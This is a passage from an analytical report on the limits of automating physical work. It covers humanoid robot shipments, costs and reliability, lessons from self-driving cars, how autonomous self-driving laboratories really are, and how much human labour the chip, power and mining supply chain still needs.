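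Counterpoint estimates that 33.6% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment and 27% into research and data production. Another 19% guided visitors or customers. Factories took 12.8% and warehouses 4.9%, a total of about 3,900 robots. In the same six months, factories probably installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots.

Many of those 3,900 robots were still being tested. Counterpoint describes factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter, and expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, said carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants", according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Interact Analysis estimated that only about 10% of the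 humanoids made in 2025 (roughly 2,000 robots) went into real-world use.

Smart Analytics Global gives a very different picture, with more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026 going to industrial and commercial uses. The two firms may be classifying uses differently, since a theme park that hires a dancing robot is a commercial customer. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. The parks may be getting good value, but a robot that greets visitors doesn't need skilled hands, and it matters little if it stops for ten minutes.

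Government demand makes the sales figures harder to interpret. Many of the Chinese orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies, which wanted robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment, according to Fortune (2026). The Standard reports in *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* that Chinese regulators are now checking whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand.

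A few deployments look more like ordinary work. AgiBot's wheeled robots load machines and assemble parts at electronics and car-parts companies. Galbot's robots have moved from a trial to daily operation in pharmacies that Galbot runs with the delivery company Meituan. Shops expose failures that laboratory tests miss, because the stock keeps changing and customers come at all hours.

### Twelve doublings

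Suppose that makers produce 20,000 humanoids a year, the highest estimate for 2025, and want to reach 100 million a year, slightly more than the number of cars and lorries the world now makes. They would have to increase production 5,000-fold. Twelve doublings give a 4,096-fold increase, so they would need a little over 12. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Growth in production | Doubling time | Time to 100 million a year |
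|---|---|---|
| Slightly more than tripling every year, as Counterpoint expects for 2026 | 7 months | 7–8 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 12 years |
| The last doubling of the world's industrial robots, by Davidson and Hadshar's figure | 6 years | 74 years |

The disputes over how to count humanoids hardly matter here. If the right figure for 2025 was 7,000 instead of 20,000, makers would need only one and a half more doublings. Starting from the roughly 50,000 that Counterpoint expects for all of 2026, they would need 11 doublings.

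Market forecasts already imply that humanoid production will double about once a year. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoids in 2030, and IDC (2026) expects 510,000, which would mean doubling every 14 months from 50,000 in 2026. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million in 2030, but it also forecast 90,000 for 2026, and Counterpoint counted about 38,000 shipped by the end of September.

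Small industries often grow this fast for a while because they can buy motors, chips and batteries from suppliers who make them in bulk for other customers. Later doublings require factories for parts that nobody else uses. Elon Musk has said that almost every component of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is new and has no existing supply chain, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Production will also stop doubling if customers don't find the robots useful.

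### Bad brains or bad bodies?

Cotra suspects that control software limits today's humanoids more than their bodies do, while Lee puts more weight on hands, joints and batteries. A skilled person operating the robot remotely can help test this. If the person can do a job through the robot that it can't do alone, its body is good enough for that job and its software is the limit. IFR notes that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require a remote human operator, which supports Cotra's view, at least for those jobs.

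Jobs that a robot can't do even when a person controls it remotely support Lee's view, and many of them involve touch. Lee points out in his exchange with Cotra that dancing is hard for people but fairly easy for robots, because it is mostly a matter of physics. Picking something up without crushing it is much harder for robots, because it takes exactly the right amount of force. Videos of robots running and boxing are therefore poor evidence that they could pack a suitcase.

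In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, argues that videos of people at work don't record what the hands feel. Many companies hope that robots will learn manual skills from such videos, but Brooks says people depend on touch far more than they realise. He describes an experiment in which a woman with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match, even though she could see well.

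He adds that the great successes of machine learning came in fields where engineers already had good ways of recording the signal. Speech recognition started from decades of work on microphones and telephone sound, and image recognition from digital cameras. Engineers have no comparable tradition of recording touch, so more of the existing kind of data might not help.

Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange between Cotra and Lee, mentions the common reply that a robot hand could combine simple pressure sensors with infrared or other signals that people lack. Self-driving cars similarly add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, because cameras can't do everything a human eye does. Robots can also measure how hard their own motors are pushing, which no video of a person shows.

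Brooks's argument is strong against learning from video alone but weaker against robots that learn from their own attempts. It would lose much of its force if hands with good sensors became common. AgiLink, an AgiBot spin-off, has made more than 15,000 robot hands and says its newest model is the first with touch sensing over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. This is a maker's claim about a sensor, and somebody still has to show that a robot can use the signals to do something it couldn't do before.

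Brooks also warns that a heavy walking robot, which constantly uses its motors to stay upright, can badly hurt anyone nearby if it loses its balance. Doubling a robot's height makes it about eight times as heavy, so a full-size humanoid can be dangerous even if a small one falls harmlessly. Wheels avoid most of this problem on flat factory floors. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027, but IFR still lists safety standards and the cost of training and maintenance among the obstacles to wider use.

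### How robot foundation models learn

For decades, engineers programmed a factory robot's movements one by one. A *robot foundation model* is a single large neural network that learns many tasks, often on several kinds of robot. Training usually has four steps:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned from text and images on the internet, so that it can already recognise a mug and understand "put the mug in the sink".
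2. People operate robots remotely to do thousands of tasks. Each recording combines the instruction, the camera images and the movements of every joint.
3. The model learns to predict the next second or so of movement from the images and the instruction. This is imitation learning, and the result is a *vision-language-action model*.
4. The robot then tries tasks itself. People correct its mistakes, and the model learns to favour movements that led to success.

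Some developers now add a *world model*, which predicts what the scene will look like after the robot moves. They hope it will help with long tasks, where the robot has to anticipate how one step affects the next.

The second step is slow and expensive because an hour of data usually takes at least an hour of somebody's time. This step is also why more than a quarter of all humanoids go to research and data production. Those robots show that companies expect the technology to work, but they aren't yet evidence that it does.

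Robots have become better at unfamiliar tasks. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 succeeded at 62% of tasks in situations it hadn't trained on, up from 32% for the previous model. In March 2025, the company said its Gemini Robotics model performed more than twice as well as other leading models on tests of this kind. A month later, the start-up Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it hadn't trained in. After training in about 100 homes, it did nearly as well in a new one as a model that had trained there.

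Long tasks remain much harder. If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 household tasks, and the winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

Robots get much better at a particular task with practice. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its newer model, by learning from its own attempts, had more than doubled its speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. In 2026, the American company Figure AI reported that several of its humanoids had sorted parcels for about 200 hours without operators stepping in, according to Kommersant's *IFR*.

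All these results come from the developers, who choose the tasks and decide what counts as a failure. The 200-hour run is impressive, but it was the best run on one repetitive job and doesn't show how often people have to step in across all the company's sites. Nobody publishes that figure for humanoids in general.

### Reliability and the cost of an hour's work

Small differences in reliability greatly change how many people a robot needs. Kommersant describes a robot at the battery maker CATL that fits connectors with more than 99% accuracy and has replaced all the manual work at that step. If it fits one connector every 30 seconds and fails 1% of the time, somebody has to correct a mistake about every 50 minutes. At 99.99% accuracy, it would run for about three and a half days between mistakes, and one person could look after dozens of robots.

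Breakdowns matter as well as mistakes. For most of 2025, Figure tested a humanoid robot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure said in November that the robot had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running time, and that the forearm was the part most likely to fail. A full-time worker would work that many hours in about seven and a half months.

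The cost of an hour's robot work is roughly

P/L + C/F + w/n,

where *P* is the price of the robot, *L* is the number of hours it works before it wears out, *C* is the cost of a repair and *F* is the number of hours between repairs. The wage of a supervisor is *w*, and *n* is the number of robots that each supervisor looks after. Electricity adds only a few cents. The example below assumes 10,000 working hours, $1,000 for each repair and a supervisor who costs $30 an hour.

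| Price of robot | Hours between repairs | Robots per supervisor | Cost per working hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 100 | 1 | $43 |
| $30,000 | 100 | 10 | $16 |
| $30,000 | 1,000 | 10 | $7 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | $14 |

The first robot is cheap to buy but costs more overall than the person it replaces. The last one costs more than three times as much to buy but is a bargain overall. If a robot works at half a person's speed, these costs double for the same amount of work.

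Price may already be the smallest obstacle. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of about $294 million, including anything else it sold. That is about $30,000 per robot, which matches the price Binder assumed for a mass-produced robot. But today's robots cannot do most of what Binder's robot does, and one with better hands might cost considerably more.

Short battery life is inconvenient but doesn't fundamentally limit robots. Lee describes prototypes that run for only an hour or two. A robot that worked for two hours and charged for one would work 16 hours a day, so a factory would need three robots to keep two working. Swapping batteries or plugging in a stationary robot avoids the charging breaks. AgiBot says its latest heavy-duty model can work 24 hours a day.

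For most factory jobs, a humanoid also has to beat the cheaper fixed robots that Lee expects to work alongside people. That leaves it competing only for the tasks those robots don't do, which are usually the least predictable part of the job.

### What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a robot that worked in demonstrations long before many people could use it. Google started its project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. A blind man rode alone through Austin in 2015, the first trip on public roads with nobody on board who could take over. Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in and around Phoenix. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in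 2020. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in every car.

Much of the delay came from rare situations. Lee recalls that Waymo's software could handle 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that nobody could extrapolate well how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Growth was fast once the cars were reliable enough. Waymo provided about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023, 100,000 in August 2024 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, when it had about 3,000 cars in six American metropolitan areas. Rides doubled about every six months on average over that period, but about every nine months after August 2024. More than a decade after the first driverless trip, Waymo was still tiny compared with the rest of its industry. Uber alone was arranging about 270 million trips a week worldwide.

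This history gives some support to both Cotra and Lee. Cotra's method of extrapolating a steady doubling would have worked well for Waymo from 2023. Lee's expectation of long delays would have worked better in 2015, when the car already seemed to drive itself. Humanoids in late 2026 look more like Waymo's cars in 2015 than in 2023, because the prototypes work but very few customers rely on them without a person standing by.

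Robots might still get through the difficult period faster. Employers could put them to work at much lower levels of reliability, because a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up again, while a car that makes a serious mistake can kill someone. Software has also improved greatly since 2015. On the other hand, driving is a single task on roads with standard signs and markings, and Waymo could fit its equipment to cars that other companies already mass-produced. Makers of humanoids have to build the body and train it to do hundreds of tasks.

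Driverless cars can also still need a lot of human help. When Waymo's rival Cruise stopped operating in 2023, the *New York Times* reported that it had employed about 1.5 operations staff for every car. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 people were on duty at any moment to advise its cars remotely, or one for every 43 cars. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Waymo's includes only the remote advisers on duty at one time. Keeping 70 on duty day and night takes about 300 employees, and other workers still have to clean the cars and change their tyres. In Atlanta, Waymo paid delivery drivers to close doors that passengers had left open, because its cars couldn't move until the doors were shut. Lee expects scattered, awkward tasks like this to keep people necessary.

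Lee's other example, Starship, had a simpler problem, since a slow delivery robot on a pavement rarely endangers anyone. But the company, founded in 2014, still had only about 2,700 robots in October 2025. It planned to have more than 12,000 by 2027, which would mean roughly doubling its fleet every year. If it succeeds, Starship will have followed a path like Waymo's, with about a decade of slow progress before rapid growth.

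### Which numbers would show a change?

Total shipments are the easiest figure to find but one of the least informative, because they include robots in showrooms as well as those on production lines. The number of humanoids doing paid work in factories and warehouses would be much more informative, especially if it covered only customers who had bought a second batch without a subsidy. UBTech expects to ship 5,000 of its industrial Walker S robots in 2026, but the number of those buyers who order more in 2027 will be better evidence than the shipment total.

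UDN's *智元上半年營收近百億 拿下全球人形機器人43%市占* explains the Worken, a measure of useful work proposed by AgiBot. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a standard. If 1,000 robots each work 10 hours a day without help at half the standard rate, they produce 5,000 Workens a day. The idea is good because the measure excludes time when robots are idle or need an operator. But a company that measures its own robots can choose a standard that makes them look productive, so the figures would need an independent check.

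The number of times an hour that a robot needs human help would give an earlier warning than sales. California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver to report how often the driver takes over, and a similar rule for robots would let outsiders compare makers. A robot that needs help once an hour has to have a person close by, but if each robot needed help only once a week, a single technician could look after a whole hall of them, as Waymo's remote staff look after dozens of cars. The figures should cover ordinary working days, not just the best run, and include the time robots spend waiting for repair.

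A fall in robots' cost per working hour, including repairs and supervision, would be the most direct sign that they were about to spread. Customers' accounts of that cost would be more reliable than makers' brochures. In the meantime, makers' profits can offer a rough check. Unitree is one of the few profitable companies in the industry. Its net profit fell by 17% in the third quarter of 2026, although revenue rose by 70%, because it more than tripled its research spending.

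Unitree's chairman, Wang Xingxing, now expects a breakthrough in robots' abilities within one to three years, though he earlier said it could take up to ten. After his remarks, JPMorgan raised its forecast of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,000 to 111,000, according to UDN's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*. Counterpoint had earlier made a forecast that will be easier to test, that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. In the first half of 2026, factories and warehouses took about 18%.

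## How much experimental science do machines already carry out?

Laboratory work is easier for robots than work in a shop or a home. Samples come in standard plates and vials, so a simple robot arm can move them without the dexterity that humanoid robots lack. In parts of chemistry, materials science and molecular biology, machines already carry out long series of experiments. They mostly repeat one kind of experiment with different ingredients, while people choose the question, supply the materials and repair the equipment. Nobody counts what share of the world's experiments machines run, but it is almost certainly small.

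### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory repeats four steps:

1. Software proposes an experiment, such as a list of ingredients, a temperature and a reaction time.
2. Machines measure out the ingredients, mix them and process them.
3. Instruments measure the result.
4. The software updates its estimate of which recipes work, and uses it to choose the next one.

In May 2026, researchers at North Carolina State and Brown universities described a system called PoLARIS that makes lead-free crystals a few billionths of a metre thick. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make the crystals brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية*. Each reaction took place in a droplet flowing through the equipment, and instruments measured the product automatically. The researchers had chosen the starting materials and the property to improve.

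Many such laboratories choose experiments with a method called Bayesian optimisation. For every recipe it has not tried, the software predicts a result and estimates how wrong the prediction might be. A common rule is to test the recipe with the highest value of

predicted result + k × uncertainty,

where *k* sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose that recipe A has a predicted brightness of 80, give or take 2, and recipe B has 70, give or take 15. If *k* is 1, A scores 82 and B scores 85, so the laboratory tests B. If B turns out dim, its uncertainty shrinks and A comes next.

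Automated science predates today's AI. In 2009, a British team reported that its robot Adam had proposed and tested hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes. The team confirmed the main results by hand.

### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

The best-known self-driving laboratory is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable. Robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and took X-ray measurements, and software identified each product from the pattern of scattered X-rays. The laboratory tried about 350 recipes, roughly 20 a day.

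*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that none of the materials was new. It found that the lab's software often matched the X-ray patterns poorly. The predictions also assumed that each element occupies its own places in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share the same places at random. The ordered and disordered versions of a material can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and chemists already knew many of the disordered versions. The A-Lab could therefore make a known compound and count it as a discovery.

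The Berkeley team replied that its aim was to show that a machine could plan and carry out syntheses, and it accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. The critics did not dispute that the robots had mixed and heated the powders. The weak step was interpreting the measurements, which matters a great deal in a self-driving laboratory because each interpretation helps determine the next experiment.

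### GPT-5 and a cheaper way to make protein

A more recent project combined OpenAI's language model GPT-5 with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' laboratory in Boston. OpenAI calls it a cloud laboratory, meaning customers run it remotely through software. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a search for cheaper ways to make protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA with an extract of broken-up bacteria, which builds the protein that the DNA encodes.

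GPT-5 wrote recipes to be tested on plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes, in four wells apiece, alongside controls. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out. Robots moved the plates between machines that dispensed the liquids, kept the plates at 30°C for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results and wrote the next batch of recipes.

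In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested about 29,500 recipes on 480 plates, or roughly 160 recipes a day. Elsewhere the paper gives totals of 36,000 recipes and 580 plates, without explaining the difference. The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by Michael Jewett's group at Stanford. Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

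People contributed more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot programs, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and adjusted some solutions after early results varied too much. Before the fourth round they also changed the DNA and improved the bacterial extract. At the same time, GPT-5 gained internet access and a copy of the Jewett group's paper. Performance then jumped, but we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed. The paper doesn't report working hours, though 46 of its 52 authors worked for Ginkgo.

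According to the published costs, the saving came from a reaction mixture that fell from $1,676 to about $1,280 a litre and produced 27% more protein per litre. About five-sixths of the fall in cost per litre came from using less extract and DNA. The standard procedure fixed both amounts, so GPT-5's main achievement was finding other ingredients that gave a high yield with less extract.

The record also depends on follow-up tests in small tubes, which the paper says were done by hand. In the robots' plates, where the mixture gets less oxygen, the winning recipe made only about a tenth as much protein. When the researchers tried another of their best recipes on 12 other proteins, it made clearly visible amounts of only six. They compared their costs with the Jewett group's published figures, so a side-by-side test of both recipes by a third laboratory would be stronger evidence.

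### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves more of the planning to software. A user describes the goal in ordinary language, and AI agents search the literature, write a procedure, check which chemicals are in stock and write the code for more than 20 instruments. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026.

An earlier account, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes how the agents improved a method for building DNA one letter at a time. They chose a different washing solution, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. Each letter then attached 97.7% of the time, about as often as in methods that people had optimised. At that rate, about 83% of copies of the eight-letter test strand would be complete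 (0.977^8), but only about 10% of 100-letter strands would be.

In its longest experiment, AutoDNA encoded an English sentence in DNA and read it back without error, which took 11,382 instrument operations. It also found a cancer-linked mutation in a DNA sample. Sözcü's *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu* reports that clinical tests had already detected the same mutation. Because both tasks had known answers, the results are more trustworthy than the A-Lab's original claims, but they show reliable laboratory work rather than discovery.

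### How autonomous are these laboratories?

*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) proposes a five-level scale. The levels that matter most here are:

- **Level 1:** AI gives advice, and a person carries out every action.
- **Level 3:** Software controls the equipment, but a person approves important steps or deals with problems.
- **Level 4:** The system chooses and runs experiments within set limits, using automatic measurements.
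- **Level 5:** The system can also change its plans, recover from failures and pursue goals with several stages, with very little help.

The table applies these definitions to systems described so far.

| System | What people did | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| The Virtual Lab (antibody fragments) | All the laboratory work | 1 |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Wrote robot programs, prepared ingredients, improved materials between rounds | 4 within a round, 3 for the whole project |
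| A-Lab | Set targets and supplied powders | 4 |
| PoLARIS | Chose starting materials and the goal | 4 |
| AutoDNA | Set goals, restocked chemicals, maintained instruments | 4, with some features of 5 |

Researchers don't agree on these grades. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) puts the A-Lab and Adam at the fourth of five levels. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts the A-Lab at the top of its five-level scale. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves its highest level for systems that can identify important problems and invent new experimental methods, which none of the laboratories in the table has done. Calling a laboratory "fully autonomous" therefore means little without specifying the scale.

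### What still needs people

Most self-driving laboratories need people to prepare samples, refill chemicals, remove waste and step in when something goes wrong. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues explain that laboratory arms often follow fixed movements and rely on every object being in exactly the right place. In their tests, people used a remote-controlled arm to deal with three staged faults: an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. Remote control lets one technician look after equipment in several places, but someone still has to come if the arm itself breaks. Students already do some of this work remotely, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

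Preparing a robot for a new experiment can take longer than running the experiment. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, a robot called Big Kahuna lets researchers run 5 to 10 times as many experiments as they could by hand. But a scientist and an engineer may need weeks to translate a new experiment into steps the robot can follow, according to Al-Ittihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يساعد العلماء على التواصل مع الروبوتات*. If preparation takes three weeks and the robot works five times as fast as a person, the robot saves time only on experiments that would take a person more than about four weeks. This helps explain why robots mostly run long, repetitive series.

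AI may shorten the preparation. The same laboratory built AutoLabs, which converts a scientist's description into instructions for Big Kahuna, and tested it on five increasingly complicated experiments. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues had AI agents develop new robot skills and practise them in simulation before trying them on real equipment. In one demonstration, their system made light-emitting nanocrystals in 96 wells, using 19 robotic stages and eight hours of heating. People set the goals and approved the plans. If this worked reliably across many laboratories, it would remove one of the main reasons for keeping engineers nearby, though the agents still depend on instruments that people designed and built.

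Animal experiments, clinical trials and field work are much harder to automate than work with standard plates and vials. AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material* reports that Ilke Arslan of Argonne National Laboratory thought humanoid robots carrying test tubes around a laboratory might be 10 to 15 years away. People may also choose to stay in charge at some large facilities. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* argues that full autonomy is too risky at shared national facilities, because a mistake could damage very expensive equipment.

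### Shortages of labour and limits of time

More robots can run more experiments at once, but they cannot make a slow process finish sooner. PoLARIS can use a new result every six minutes, so in 12 hours it can make 120 choices, each informed by the previous results. If each choice had to wait for a 20-hour protein reaction like those at Ginkgo, 120 choices in a row would take 100 days.

Even so, incubation accounts for little of the roughly six months Ginkgo's project took. Six rounds of 20 to 30 hours each take 5 to 7.5 days if all the plates in a round run together. Most of the project's time must have gone on preparing materials, waiting for machines, improving procedures and running plates in batches, all of which better automation could shorten.

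AutoDNA's experiments show both kinds of limit. Its agents cut the total time from about 24 hours to less than 7 by running two similar procedures together. When they tried to shorten the chemical reaction, the yield fell and they stopped.

Clinical trials involve much longer waits. Directly testing whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over five years takes about five years. Many trials are also slow because the treatment helps only a little, so they need many patients to distinguish its effect from chance. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/(size of effect)^2, so a treatment that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Better drugs could therefore shorten recruitment considerably, even if the follow-up period stayed the same.

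Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that a malaria vaccine spent 23 years in trials, while covid vaccines won approval in nine months. The covid vaccines show that much of the usual delay comes from money, administration and waiting between stages. They are a less useful guide to drugs against ageing, because their benefits might take decades to appear.

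AI can also make some experiments unnecessary. For decades, biologists worked out the shapes of proteins by growing crystals, which could take months or years. AlphaFold can now predict many of these shapes. But its developers trained it on structures that people had already measured, and few other fields have such a large and tidy collection of results. According to Inference Magazine, laboratories also record their methods inconsistently and rarely publish failures, so AI has much less to learn from than it does in computing.

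### How much of research is physical?

US spending figures allow a rough estimate of how researchers divide their time between computers and laboratories, which no official statistics record. Businesses do nearly four-fifths of American research and development, and about a quarter of that business share takes place in software, internet and other information companies. Universities do about a tenth of the total, and only about 5% of their spending goes to computer science and mathematics. Fields in which people work almost entirely on computers therefore account for about a fifth of all US research and development.

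For the other four-fifths of research, the nearest guide is Epoch AI's judgement that reasoning, writing and coding would be enough for six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks. If the same proportion applied there, computers could handle about 54% of all research work, and the remaining 46% would be at least partly physical.

This estimate could easily be wrong by 15 or 20 percentage points in either direction. It counts tasks instead of hours, and a medical scientist's job differs from that of an engineer who designs aircraft. Some of the other eight tasks are also mainly planning. Still, the estimate suggests physical work is too large a share of research to ignore. If AI did the computer work instantly and the physical 46% took as long as before, research would go only about 2.2 times as fast.

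Moving people into laboratories could relieve the bottleneck, but Inference Magazine calculates that the United States would need around 1.4 million medical scientists, up from about 146,000 now, to run ten times as many experiments of the present kind. It would also need new buildings, which typically take a year or two to put up. Better-chosen experiments would reduce the number of scientists needed, but the trial with laboratory novices suggests that inexperienced recruits might struggle even with AI advice.

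### Signs that machines are taking over laboratory work

Investment has grown faster than published results. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants AI to run physical experiments, announced $300 million of funding in September 2025, and Lila Sciences, which has similar aims, had raised about $550 million by that autumn. In November 2025, the US government launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, and ordered a review of the robotic laboratories at its national research centres. The following month, Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain. Investors and governments evidently expect laboratory automation to work, but a laboratory can buy robots and leave them idle. Repeat orders from laboratories that have used the machines for a year would be better evidence that it does.

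The number of experiments per technician would show whether machines were replacing labour. The count of technicians should include everyone who prepares materials, writes robot programs or repairs equipment, not only those in the room during a run. As with humanoid robots, the average time between human interventions, including remote ones, would be more informative than the length of the longest run.

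*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring what share of important decisions need a person's approval and how often the system completes the whole cycle from proposal to measured result. If people must approve 10 of the 200 important decisions in a run, the first figure is 5%. Both figures are necessary because a laboratory that never asks for approval but completes only half its experiments is not very useful.

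The best protection against another dispute like the one over the A-Lab is for a second laboratory to make the same material or reproduce the same yield, preferably with different equipment. If self-driving laboratories were close to taking over most experimental work, their results should pass such checks about as often as those of good human teams, and they should be able to switch to an unfamiliar experiment within days, without new engineering.

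A late sign would be machines building and installing a new kind of scientific instrument, because research often advances by measuring something that earlier instruments could not detect.

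## How much human work do chips, power and data centres still need?

Self-driving laboratories, like all other AI, run on chips that people still help to make. A developer can copy a model in seconds, but each copy needs chips to run on, electricity to power them and a building to keep them cool. AI could therefore multiply without people only if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres. Forecasters watch how much work people still do in this chain to judge how far away self-sufficient AI is.

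### Three feedback loops

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, describes three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress:

- In the **software loop**, AI finds better ways to train and run AI on the same chips.
- In the **chip technology loop**, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, so that each new chip can do more.
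- In the **chip production loop**, AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories and equipment that make them.

The software loop is the fastest because a developer can use a better training method in its next model, within weeks or months. A new chip design takes a year or more to reach customers, and each batch of chips spends about three months in the plant. Increasing production is the slowest because it requires a great deal of physical work and new plants, which take years to build. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people rarely discuss the production loop because it would come last. But in her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to eventually run out of pure software improvements and need more hardware to keep growing.

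Companies are already trying to automate chip design. In June 2026, the design-software company Cadence announced what it called the "first fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design" (cited in *Between Spark and Silicon*, 2026). The experience of chip designers who use it would be better evidence than the seller's description.

### Who works in the chain, and how long expansion takes

AI chip production "scales only as fast as the slowest link", as Epoch AI puts it. For each link, the table gives an example of employment and of the time needed to add capacity. The time for mines comes from Manalo (2026), *From Discovery to Delay*. The other figures are approximate and come from company announcements and official statistics for 2023 to 2025.

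| Link | People employed | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 40,000 in US metal mines | 16 years from discovery to production |
| Wafer making | More than 4,000 at Siltronic, one of the five largest makers | 2.5 years for a GlobalWafers plant in Texas |
| Chip fabrication | 84,000 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips | 3.5 years for TSMC's first plant in Arizona |
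| Fabrication equipment | 44,000 at ASML | More than a year from order to delivery of an advanced machine |
| Power generation | 400,000 in US electricity supply, including the grid | Nearly 5 years from asking for a grid connection to opening |
| Data-centre construction | 6,000 on one site in Abilene, Texas | A little over a year until the first building opened |

### Mining: driverless trucks and slow permits

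Haul trucks, which carry rock out of open mines, are among the most automated machines in the chain. Komatsu sold the first commercial system in 2008 and deployed its 1,000th very large driverless truck in April 2026, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). Recent growth has been much faster. The table combines counts from the July 2024 edition of GlobalData's survey of autonomous trucks, GlobeNewswire's summary of the 2025 edition and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). The last column is calculated by subtraction.

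| July | Autonomous haul trucks | In China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | Fewer than 927 | More than 1,153 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

The number of autonomous trucks has been doubling in less than 18 months, but China accounted for about 95% of the growth in the latest year. Elsewhere, the number rose by only 6%. The count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, and many of the Chinese trucks are much smaller than Komatsu's.

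Most mining equipment still needs an operator on board. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* reports that autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely operated machines make up 4.2% of the main types of mobile equipment, up from less than 1% in 2020. Mines adopted them slowly at first because they cost a lot, needed reliable wireless connections and had to work with older systems.

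The Roy Hill iron mine in Australia has 78 driverless trucks. They took more than three years to move their first 100 million tonnes and five months to move the latest 100 million, according to the companies' own figures in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). If each truck would otherwise need four drivers to run day and night, the fleet replaces about 300 drivers.

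Some of those jobs turn into other jobs. At the Boddington gold mine, also in Australia, many former drivers now supervise the machines from a control room, according to the magazine Mine. Companies in the Pilbara, Australia's main iron region, also run driverless trains and drills, but workers still fly in for shifts in heat above 40°C, according to *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (2023). People are still needed to change tyres, repair crushers and free anything that gets stuck.

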